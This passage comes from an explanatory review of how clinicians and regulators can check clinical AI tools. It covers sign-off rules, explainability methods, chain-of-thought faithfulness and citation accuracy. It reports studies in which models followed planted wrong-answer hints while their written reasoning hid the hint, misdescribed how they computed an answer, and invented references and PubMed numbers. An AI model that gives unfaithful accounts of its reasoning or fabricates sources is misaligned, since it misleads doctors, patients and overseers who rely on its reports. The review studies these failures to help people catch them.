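| Purpose, users and patients | For family doctors treating women with a simple bladder infection; not for emergencies | Confirm that the patient belongs to this group |
| Inputs | Age, pregnancy, allergies, medicines and latest kidney test, all from the record | See "no allergies recorded" and add the reaction to penicillin |
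| Method and validation | The tool searches the 2026 guideline and a language model words the answer; doctors found 12 errors in 1,000 test answers, 5 of them about patients with kidney disease | Check more carefully if the patient has kidney disease |
| Facts about this patient | The guideline passage, which allows the drug only if the kidneys work well enough, and a warning that the record contains no kidney test | Order the test or choose another drug |

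The warning about the missing kidney test is the most valuable of these. With only a link to the guideline, the doctor could find the condition about kidney function but would have to search the record to learn that nobody had tested it. In the FDA's example of an exempt tool for kidney failure, the software also shows how the patient's data match the guideline and reports what is missing.

If the guideline listed other suitable antibiotics, the tool would have to show those too, because FDA's allowance covers only cases with one appropriate option. The passage would also let the doctor catch an invented seven-day course, and its date might prompt the doctor to look for a newer guideline.

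### Links, citations and sign-off

Developers can make outputs easier to check by linking them to their sources. A note-taker can link each sentence to the matching lines of the transcript, much as the software in the Tortus study did for its reviewers. A guideline tool can open the cited passage when the doctor clicks on it. Either tool can also require sign-off, so that nothing enters the record until a clinician approves it. Links save the doctor from hunting for the evidence, while sign-off only guarantees that someone had a chance to look at the output.

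Even with links, checking takes time. At five seconds a sentence, a doctor would need about two and a half minutes to check a note of average length in the Tortus study, or about an hour for 25 patients. That uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. To notice an omission such as the penicillin rash, the doctor would have to remember the rash or reread the transcript, which averaged 110 sentences in the same study.

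NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, tells hospitals and practices to make sure that users review and approve a scribing tool's output before anyone acts on it. It lists automation bias among the risks. It also suggests questions for buyers, including whether users can see the transcript after the tool writes the note, correct it, and control what goes into other systems. A tool without a visible transcript doesn't automatically fail, because these are questions rather than requirements.

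Ease of checking also affects whether a tool counts as a medical device in the UK. NHS England thinks a product that only produces transcripts, which a qualified user can easily verify, is probably not a device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise them probably is. As under the American exemption, software that is harder to check is more likely to be regulated.

NHS England's separate advice on patient data, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, states that the person using the tool is "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record. They must check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any errors before signing off the summary. The organisation can then delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

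Deleting transcripts protects privacy, but it also removes the basis for the note. The doctor who signs the note may be the only person who can ever compare it with the conversation. If a colleague questions the seven-day course a month later, there may be nothing left to check it against. Keeping a random sample of transcripts for audit would be a reasonable compromise, and the exception for safety monitoring seems to allow it.

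*California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, requires health facilities and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. Letters must carry the notice at the beginning, and online chats must display it throughout. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't define those words or require any record of the review.

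Unlike California, NHS England considers it good practice to add a line to a reviewed letter saying that an AI tool helped write it and that a professional has checked it and takes responsibility for it. California's exemption for reviewed messages makes sense if review makes the message the clinician's own work. But if the clinician only skimmed it, the patient has lost a warning that might have led them to question a strange instruction.

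### The objection about liability

Sign-off may shift blame to the clinician without making the patient safer. A supplier can point to the instruction to check every note, while a hospital can count on time savings that depend on clinicians checking little. Clinicians do miss errors, as the residents at NYU Langone did. In the United States, a tool that meets the four criteria also avoids FDA's device review, so if clinicians don't check its output, there may have been no independent check.

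Signing the note doesn't necessarily transfer all the legal liability, however. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted". An NHS trust or general practice cannot delegate its duty of care to patients, so it may have to pay a claim even when the supplier was at fault. It may then take legal action against the supplier. NHS England advises organisations to settle these responsibilities in their contracts. The clinician is still professionally responsible for the note.

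In 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the July version as requiring health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve professionals' independent judgement when they use decision-support software. The bill's author warned that having a human in the loop "is not a panacea". But according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have added protection for clinicians who override such software and addressed responsibility when they don't.

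Defenders of sign-off can reply that doctors are already responsible for letters they dictate and notes that trainees draft for them. Removing sign-off would leave the same errors in the record with nobody responsible for looking for them. If doctors check badly, the solution is to give them the transcript, enough time and regular audits. NHS England also wants organisations to collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's.

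This reply is convincing for consultation notes, where the doctor remembers the conversation and can correct the draft quickly. It is weaker for a summary of several hundred documents, because a doctor with time to check it thoroughly would have little need for the summary. The FDA accepts that review offers little protection in an emergency, when there is no time for it. A clinic that allows thirty seconds per summary creates much the same problem, but the US exemption depends on the software's purpose, regardless of how busy the clinic is.

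## The view that the tool should show how it reached its answer

Some reviewers want the tool to show how it reached a statement, as well as the source for it. A source shows whether the statement could be right, but only an account of the process can explain why the tool produced it and where the tool is likely to fail next. For example, a doctor who checks the urinary infection note against the transcript will see that the seven-day course should be three days, but not why the tool wrote seven. If it wrote seven because antibiotic courses often last a week, it will probably go wrong again whenever someone prescribes a shorter one. If it copied the number from an example in its instructions, the developer can fix the fault in minutes.

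In March 2025 the AI Airlock held a workshop on such explanations. According to the MHRA's report, delegates thought a regulator that doesn't understand how an algorithm works would struggle to predict its failures. They also thought different groups need different explanations. Developers have to find and fix faults, while regulators want proof that the product is safe and works as it should. Clinicians need to judge whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice. Most patients don't want technical detail, but to give informed consent they need a plain account of how a decision about their health was made.

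Regulators will mostly use global explanations, which describe how a model behaves across all cases, while clinicians will mostly use local ones, which concern a single patient. Delegates warned that too much detail can lower users' confidence and too little can lead to blind trust. They favoured a short summary that users can expand for more detail.

### Written statements and displayed reasoning

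The simplest method is an explainability statement, a written description of what data a system uses and how it turns them into an output. OncoFlow, the breast cancer tool in the Airlock's pilot, has one. Delegates found that existing statements often include too little about how users will interpret the information, and some wanted a template endorsed by the regulator. Because the statement is the same for every patient, it can explain the tool's design but not how the tool reached a particular answer.

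A model can show its reasoning for a particular answer by writing out the steps that lead to its conclusion, which researchers call a chain of thought. OncoFlow presents these steps as a kind of flowchart from the patient's reports to the suggested treatment, so that a doctor can pick out a step that looks wrong. Delegates also wanted the steps to show any missing data. They pointed out that a tool working only from the record may have no information about a patient's preferences or home life, which cancer teams normally discuss.

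### Measuring the influence of each input

OncoFlow's developers used two methods, SHAP and LIME, to estimate the influence of each part of the input. Neither method relies on anything the model writes about itself. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players, and it treats the parts of the input as the players.

Suppose a developer wants to know why the tool wrote "seven days" in the note. The developer considers only two parts of the transcript, the drug's name and the doctor's words "for three days", removes each in turn, and records how likely the tool is to write "seven". The figures in this example are invented.

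| What the tool receives | Chance of writing "seven" |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 20% |
| The drug's name only | 80% |
| "For three days" only | 10% |
| Both parts | 60% |

Adding the drug's name raises the chance by 60 points if it goes in first (from 20% to 80%) and by 50 points if it goes in second (from 10% to 60%). Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

drug's name: ½ × [(80 − 20) + (60 − 10)] = +55 points

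"for three days": ½ × [(10 − 20) + (60 − 80)] = −15 points

Together they come to +40 points, which is the rise from 20% with neither part to 60% with both. The doctor's words made the tool less likely to answer "seven", but the drug's name raised that likelihood by much more. A developer who saw this would want to test other drugs that usually come in week-long courses.

With more parts, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so in practice SHAP estimates the values. LIME makes many altered copies of one input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model's behaviour on similar inputs, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

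Both methods work from outside the model. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods show which features mattered but not what associations the model has learned. The +55 doesn't show whether the model links seven days with nitrofurantoin in particular or with antibiotics in general, and the two faults would affect different patients.

Earlier work by MHRA had objected more broadly that such methods often add a layer of interpretation without showing how the model works. Delegates at the workshop noted that SHAP and LIME rely on their own models, which also need explaining, and that statistical weights may not match clinical reasoning. One suggestion was to compare several methods and put more trust in results they agree on. That is sensible, although methods that all work by altering the input could share the same errors.

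### What OncoFlow found

OncoFlow's developers wanted to know whether simpler models are easier to explain but less accurate. The MHRA reports that they used 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports on breast cancer patients from Barts Health, an NHS trust in London. Clinical labels on the reports served as the correct answers. The developers trained on 80% of the data and split the rest between testing and validation. They planned to compare hand-written rules, a language model further trained on clinical data, and a hybrid that used rules for simple items such as dates and a language model for harder ones such as lymph node status.

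The rules worked for dates and numbers but did poorly overall, because they couldn't connect a tumour's characteristics with other findings when reports varied in style. The best language model setup extracted the relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy, with the help of clinical rules in its prompt. The developers added retrieval for the second task, matching patients to treatments. The best version found the relevant British and European guidelines 92% of the time and matched drug-treatment protocols without error. It had more trouble where guidelines overlapped or gave no clear criteria for a subgroup of patients. MHRA doesn't say whether the tool's 3.4% fabrication rate is a share of facts, recommendations or patients, so readers can't compare it with other tools' rates.

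The regulator's earlier work had also called the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth, since simpler models may be just as accurate. But OncoFlow's results suggest that simpler models are less accurate on free-text cancer reports. MHRA gives no scores for how explainable each model was, so the study measured accuracy but not transparency.

The SHAP results look medically sensible. Distant metastasis, HER2 status, tumour size and spread into nearby vessels strongly influenced the output, and the side of the body had a moderate influence. A ranking like this might reveal that a tool relied on something irrelevant, such as the hospital's letterhead. It is less useful for catching individual errors, because a tool can weigh the right features overall and still confuse left with right in one patient's report.

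The developers also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as "extremely important", and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the inputs and the logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Fifteen valued knowing how the model weighted clinical features. All 16 wanted to know about uncertainty, nine in detail and seven as a simple flag.

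The clinicians expected the most detail in high-risk or acute cases, when they often have the least time to read it. The survey is also small, and it records what clinicians would like to see, which may differ from what would help them catch errors.

### Whether the displayed steps produce the answer

Displayed reasoning can help people trace errors only if it is related to how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such reasoning "faithful". (The word has a different meaning in "faithfulness error", which concerns how a statement relates to its source.) *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how people evaluate these models, and argues for scoring it separately from correctness, since a model can be right for reasons other than those it displays.

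Many developers assume, without testing it, that a model's displayed reasoning reflects what the model computed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers that involve displayed reasoning. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 had central claims that depend on this assumption.

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and support each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

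This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor would also reach the right answer with one of them missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing steps one at a time understates their combined influence. They also report that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign that the reasoning was often unfaithful. But the models had originally answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, so the correction rates are based on very few cases. Overall, removing steps slightly lowered accuracy for all three models.

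Their test with misleading hints is more worrying. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would see a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign of what had prompted it. Something similar could happen in a clinic if a doctor typed a mistaken hunch into the tool and got back a persuasive case for it.

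Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the questions by reversing a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), swapping "acute" for "chronic", or altering the patient's age or sex. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning still covered the acute illness, and it chose the same drug.

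Across the 11 models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could examine, 72.9% of such changes did not appear in the reasoning and didn't alter the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still acceptable, or at least arguable, in 98.5%. But the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. A model might have considered the change and found it irrelevant without mentioning it, so the researchers ran two further tests. They deleted or altered parts of the reasoning and had the models continue from there, which moved accuracy by 1.6 points or less in 11 of 14 models. They also asked nine models to answer without displaying any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well.

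Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it didn't drive the choice of answer. They distinguish this from reasoning that misdescribes the process, which they did not test for. Most of their models were small, and both medical studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model may select an option before it writes any reasoning. The written steps could influence the answer more in a task that takes several steps to work out. In the test by Kim and colleagues, for instance, o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, fabricated far less than GPT-4o.

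Tests outside medicine have also found that models use hints without mentioning them. Barez and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate the problem, because reasoning can omit one influence and still describe the others correctly. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They still recommend that developers keep showing the reasoning for communication and monitoring, and that its faithfulness be tested before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

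### Whether it helps doctors anyway

An explanation might help a doctor even if it had no part in producing the answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

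Practising radiologists who saw the tool's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear benefit. These results are the best evidence that a tool's reasoning is worth showing.

Whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest, is less clear. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation did so 25.0% to 30.6% of the time, depending on whether that explanation was correct. Some of the benefit may have come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The advantage over a diagnosis with little explanation remained after a statistical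 adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, although that also removed many of the cases where help could make a difference.

A radiologist can assess a model's written reasoning on its merits, as they would a colleague's argument, whether or not that reasoning produced the diagnosis. That is a good reason to show the reasoning to clinicians. But the reasoning doesn't help a regulator predict the next failure, because that requires knowing what the model responds to.

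### Tracing an answer inside the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to try to find out how it reached its answers. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they mapped which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

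One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The question was which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances". That is a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named pre-eclampsia, but the map showed features for it becoming active, driven mainly by the pregnancy and then by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active but mattered less to the answer.

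The map describes an approximation of the model, so the researchers checked it on the real model. They suppressed the pre-eclampsia features and ran the prompt again. The model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. Reading displayed reasoning alone can't confirm a cause this way, because it doesn't involve changing the suspected cause and observing the result.

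The same work suggests one way fabrications arise. Features that lead to an "I can't answer" response seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. The model answered that it had no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays, but it named a sport apparently at random when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features. If the mechanism is similar for drugs, a familiar drug could be riskier than an obscure one, because its name might suppress the "I can't answer" response even when the model lacks the dose. Nobody has shown this for drugs, but a developer could test it.

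Internal tracing can also contradict a model's account of how it reached an answer. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

The method is far from routine use in hospitals. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The pregnancy case was a textbook one. In another case, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, they couldn't tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. They warn against taking their example as a reason to trust medical answers without a human expert. A hospital that buys a commercial tool usually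 has no access to the model's internals, so only the company that built the model could do this work.

### Finding the stage that failed

A less ambitious approach is to sort errors by their probable cause. Liang (2026), in *HART*, presents a program that assigns one of five causes to a passage already marked as fabricated and searches for evidence of the true facts. The search worked fairly well, ranking suitable evidence first 80% of the time for passages written by one general-purpose model and 75% for those by another. The program identified the cause with 83% accuracy, but about 84% of the passages had the same cause, "fabrication heuristic", so always giving that label would have done just as well. The label means little more than that the model made something up. The passages were about general knowledge, so the results may not carry over to clinical text.

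Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, locate errors by experiment. Their benchmark has 7,031 questions about medical images, and a model must answer each in three stages, first describing the image, then recalling the relevant medical knowledge, and finally combining the two. For a brain scan, it might note that the fluid looks bright, recall that fluid is bright on one type of MRI scan (T2-weighted) and dark on another (T1-weighted), and conclude that the scan is T2-weighted. The researchers then replace the model's output at one stage with a reference version, let the model finish, and check whether the answer improves.

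The weak stage depended on the questions. On one set of radiology questions, giving 11 models a correct description of the image raised their average accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, and giving them the correct knowledge raised it by 4.6. On a harder set, the gains were 13.8 points for the description and 33.4 for the knowledge. A developer who sees the first pattern should improve how the model reads images, and one who sees the second should improve its medical knowledge, perhaps through retrieval. The final stage, drawing the conclusion, was seldom the main problem. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate of the models, made errors in 25.8% of its image descriptions but in only 2.3% of its conclusions when the earlier stages were correct.

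These results also suggest that the answer sometimes depends on the written reasoning, since changing a stage often changed the answer. However, a language model wrote the reference stages, and Yang and colleagues kept only those that supported the correct answer, so some of them may have revealed it. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds checked a tenth of the benchmark and mostly agreed with the automated judge about which stages contained errors. Their agreement is some evidence that the judge is reliable, but it doesn't rule out that the reference stages revealed answers.

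The benchmark doesn't cover clinical notes, but a developer could run the same experiment on a note-taker that first lists the facts and then writes the note from the list, as one of the Tortus designs did. Suppose the correct course of an antibiotic is three days, but the note gives seven. If the list gives three, the error arose in the second stage. If the list gives seven, the developer can correct it to three, run the second stage again and see whether the note changes.

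## Whether a citation shows that a statement is supported

The four views first disagree about citations. An answer full of references will reassure someone who wants a source for every statement. Someone who trusts measured error will ask how often those references support the text. A clinician who means to check the answer needs a passage short enough to read between patients. Someone who wants to know how the tool reached its answer will also doubt that the references show this, because a tool can write first and look for references afterwards.

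### Four questions about one citation

Checking a citation means asking whether the source exists, whether it is relevant, whether it supports the statement, and whether it supports all of the statement. A program can answer the first question by looking up the reference, but answering the last requires reading the source and comparing it with the statement, detail by detail.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support:

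citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

A reviewer needs both recall and precision, because a developer can easily raise one alone. A tool could get high recall by citing every page it can find after every sentence, but most of those citations would be irrelevant, so its precision would be very low. If it instead cited one easily supported sentence correctly and left the rest uncited, it would have perfect precision but low recall.

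Suppose a guideline tool answers a question about bladder infections with five statements and four citations. The answer and its sources are invented.

| Statement | What the cited source contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin is a first-choice drug for a simple bladder infection. | A guideline that lists it as a first choice | Supports all of it |
| The usual course is 100 mg twice a day for three days. | A drug reference that gives the dose but not the duration | Supports part of it |
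| The drug works poorly in people with kidney disease. | A trial of the drug that excluded people with kidney disease | Relevant, but no support |
| Most women feel better within two days. | A paper on knee surgery | Exists, but irrelevant |
| She should return if she develops a fever. | *(no citation)* | No support |

Only the first statement has full support, so recall is 1/5, or 20%, and precision is 1/4, or 25%. All four sources exist (100%), three are relevant (75%), and two support at least part of their statement (50%). The company could truthfully advertise any of these three percentages or the 25% precision.

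If the tool added a second citation for the three-day duration, the two citations together would fully support the dose statement. Liu and colleagues give credit to citations that support a statement together even if neither does alone, so both would count. Recall would rise to 2/5 and precision to 3/5.

The two measures can also rank tools in opposite orders. In *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues report on a contest in which experts graded answers to health questions from the public. In one entry using a small Llama model, 92.4% of citations supported their sentence, but only 73.8% of sentences had a supporting citation. For the same team's entry with a larger Llama model, the figures were 79.0% and 87.6%. The small model's entry is better for readers concerned about citations that don't support their sentence, while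 the larger model's is better for those concerned about missing support.

### When chatbots invented the paper

In 2023 and 2024, many chatbots gave inaccurate references. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, asked six of them for ten references on each of ten medical prompts. Their score adds two points each for errors in the title, journal, authors or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), and one point each for a wrong date, wrong link or irrelevant subject, so the worst possible score is 11. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing both had a median of 11, Perplexity had 7, and the research tools SciSpace and Elicit had 1. Bard produced no references.

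ChatGPT got the title wrong in 82 of its 100 references, while SciSpace and Elicit never did. But Aljamaan and colleagues marked 60 of SciSpace's references and 58 of Elicit's as irrelevant. Their relevance test was crude, since it only looked for the prompt's keywords in the title, abstract and keyword list. Even if those references were irrelevant, the score would barely reflect it, because a genuine paper on entirely the wrong subject gets only 1 of 11 possible error points. A later adaptation, in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, drops relevance and scores only the bibliographic details. Neither version measures whether a cited paper supports the statement it is attached to.

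Models still invent references when they answer without searching the web. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) report a March 2026 test in which they switched off web search in three models and asked for papers on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. Of 300 references, 85 (28.3%) did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. The subject seems to matter too. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 1 of 35 references for a general review of depression, but 11 of 24 for a specialised review of binge eating disorder. That fits the birthday argument, since the famous papers on depression probably appear many times in a model's training data.

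Asking a model for PubMed numbers makes an invented reference look real. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, gives each paper a number. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite these numbers for every claim about six rare nerve and muscle diseases. Of the 577 numbers it gave, 5.9% did not exist, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 15.3% belonged to relevant ones. PubMed holds tens of millions of papers, numbered more or less in sequence, so a made-up number usually belongs to some paper. The references to unrelated papers are therefore best seen as invented, even though their numbers exist.

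Searching the literature before answering largely solves the problem of fabricated citations. The most prominent example is OpenEvidence, an American tool that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. According to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, the company reports that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. By the rule of three, a fabrication rate above about 0.06% is unlikely. They did not test whether the cited papers support the answers.

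In *Trust, truth and transparency*, four of nine chatbots, including the standard version of ChatGPT-5, gave no references for surgical information until the prompt asked for them.

### Real sources that support only part of a statement

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated audit of whether the web pages that models cite support their medical answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, summarise its result as half or more of a model's responses lacking full support. Ahmed and colleagues give a range of 50% to 90% and call those responses "unsupported", which sounds much worse. A response can lack full support because of one sentence, so the share of unsupported statements could be much lower. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that valid links did not guarantee full support even when models retrieved sources through web search.

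Zhang and colleagues gave 14 current models the same sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, together with 222 questions that a language model had written from those guidelines. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the cited section, and an automated judge then assessed whether it supported the whole claim. The judge agreed closely with two of the researchers on 70 examples.

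The last column below adds claims for which the judge found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had received.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | Including evidence found elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
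| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 made 645 claims with an exact quotation. Only two had no support at all from their quotations, and none was contradicted. The most common fault was a claim that included a detail missing from its quotation. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, and the quotation gave the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Claude Opus 5 also writes longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each quotation has more to support, but it scored lower even on sentences of similar length.

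The 37.1% is a poor measure of how often Claude Opus 5 made things up, because most of the missing evidence was in text it had read but not quoted. Most models also did better when Zhang and colleagues told them explicitly that the quotations had to support every point. The more worrying errors were rarer. Opus 5 made a recommendation stronger than the source did in 40 claims and widened the group of patients in nine. Real use would probably produce more unsupported claims, because the guidelines in this test always contained the answer.

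Ahmed and colleagues built a tool that draws on a structured collection of facts from PubMed and rare-disease references. All 203 papers it cited were real and in the right field. They report "99% claim-support agreement" from an audit of 200 claims, but that figure counts every claim the cited abstract did not contradict. The abstract directly supported 53% of the claims. For another 46%, the abstract was on the right topic but did not state the claim, although the full paper may have done so.

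*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) reports a harsher result. It tested four models on 500 biomedical questions, and only 27% to 41% of citations supported their sentence. Giving the models the correct documents improved the answers but barely improved the citations, so poor searching can't be the main cause. The low figures may partly reflect errors by the small entailment model that *VERICITE* used to check the citations. When *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried an off-the-shelf checker of the same type, it recognised only 34% of the supporting sentences that human annotators had marked. The true rate of support in *VERICITE* could therefore be much higher.

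Invented references thus remain a problem in models that answer from memory, but tools that search now cite real ones. These are usually relevant to the claim, and the common failure is now that they support only part of it. It is unclear how often this happens in OpenEvidence. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin library association, describes a study by Paije Wilson and four colleagues that found inaccuracies in how the tool summarises its sources, but the notice gives no rate.

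In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system wrote which. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all five measures, including source quality and ease of verification. But in the main analysis they saw the text without its citations. Half the comparisons took about two minutes or less, and agreement on which answer was easier to verify was little better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The preference was similar among physicians who did see the citations. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed. The study shows which answers look well sourced to a busy specialist,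 but nobody in it checked a claim against a paper.

### How a correct citation can mislead

A citation can pass all four tests and still lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. The simplest case is a guideline that a newer one has replaced, which is a risk with any fixed collection. Zhang and colleagues' collection, for example, includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 one on cholesterol. Models also differ in how recent their sources are. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* reports that, when tested, GPT-4o cited guidelines from 2022 and 2023, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cited mostly guidelines from 2021 and 2022. A doctor can see a guideline's date but has to look elsewhere to learn whether it has been replaced.

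The source may also be about the wrong patients. Advice for people with diabetes may not suit everyone with high blood pressure, and advice written for one country may not suit another. Eleven clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence for *Promise or Precaution* and found that searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere. A doctor in Kenya could receive an accurate quotation from an American guideline that assumes tests the local hospital doesn't have.

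Missing exceptions, such as the 14-day limit on the leg-clot treatment, are harder to spot, because nothing in the quoted line suggests reading on.

Chu and colleagues tested whether readers notice when another part of the source contradicts a statement. They gave 30 members of the public short answers beside their source documents, and asked which sentences were fit to cite as written. Some sentences had both supporting and contradicting evidence. Participants rejected 27.9% of these with no highlighting, 23.4% when a click highlighted only the supporting passages, and 51.9% when it also highlighted the contradicting ones. The drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could be chance, but highlighting only the supporting passages gave no benefit, even though the highlights were correct. Doctors might do better on medical text, but a clinical tool that shows only supporting passages uses the same design.

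A tool that attaches references after writing can easily end up searching only for support. *MedCite* (2025) prints a prompt that gives a model a finished statement and tells it to find documents "that supports the statement", with no request for documents that disagree. Medical studies often conflict, so a search like this can find a respectable paper for a doubtful claim. Gupta and colleagues asked contestants to look for contradicting papers as well as supporting ones, and most did badly. In the expert evaluation, the organisers' own baseline did best, but only about 8% of the papers it labelled as contradicting actually contradicted the statement.

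Attaching references late can also make the measurement unreliable. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six medical research systems and reported that a repair step raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer objected that the step checked only whether the new references existed, not whether they were relevant to the claims.

A late reference may still support the claim, but it can't satisfy a reviewer who wants to know how the tool arrived at it.

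### Wrong links and missing links

Supporters of citations can reasonably reply that, despite all these faults, a citation gives readers something to check. In the aspirin example, anyone who compares the claim with the quotation can see that they need to look up "12 weeks". Without the quotation, they would need to check every detail. Hospitals can also check a random sample of citations, count the bad ones and send the result to the supplier.

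A citation helps catch an unsupported statement only if somebody checks the cited paper. Ahmed and colleagues argue that citing a real but unrelated paper is worse than citing nothing, because a doctor who spot-checks the citation will find that the paper exists and may stop there. That seems too strong, since the title alone would often show that the paper is from another field. But their warning is fair for the more common case, where the paper is about the right disease but doesn't quite make the claim.

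Checking a claim against its source takes longer when the source is long. Few doctors will search a long NICE guideline, such as those SmartGuideline cites, for a single dose, but they can compare a claim with one quoted sentence in seconds. The argument that doctors can check citations themselves is therefore much stronger for quotations than for links to whole documents.
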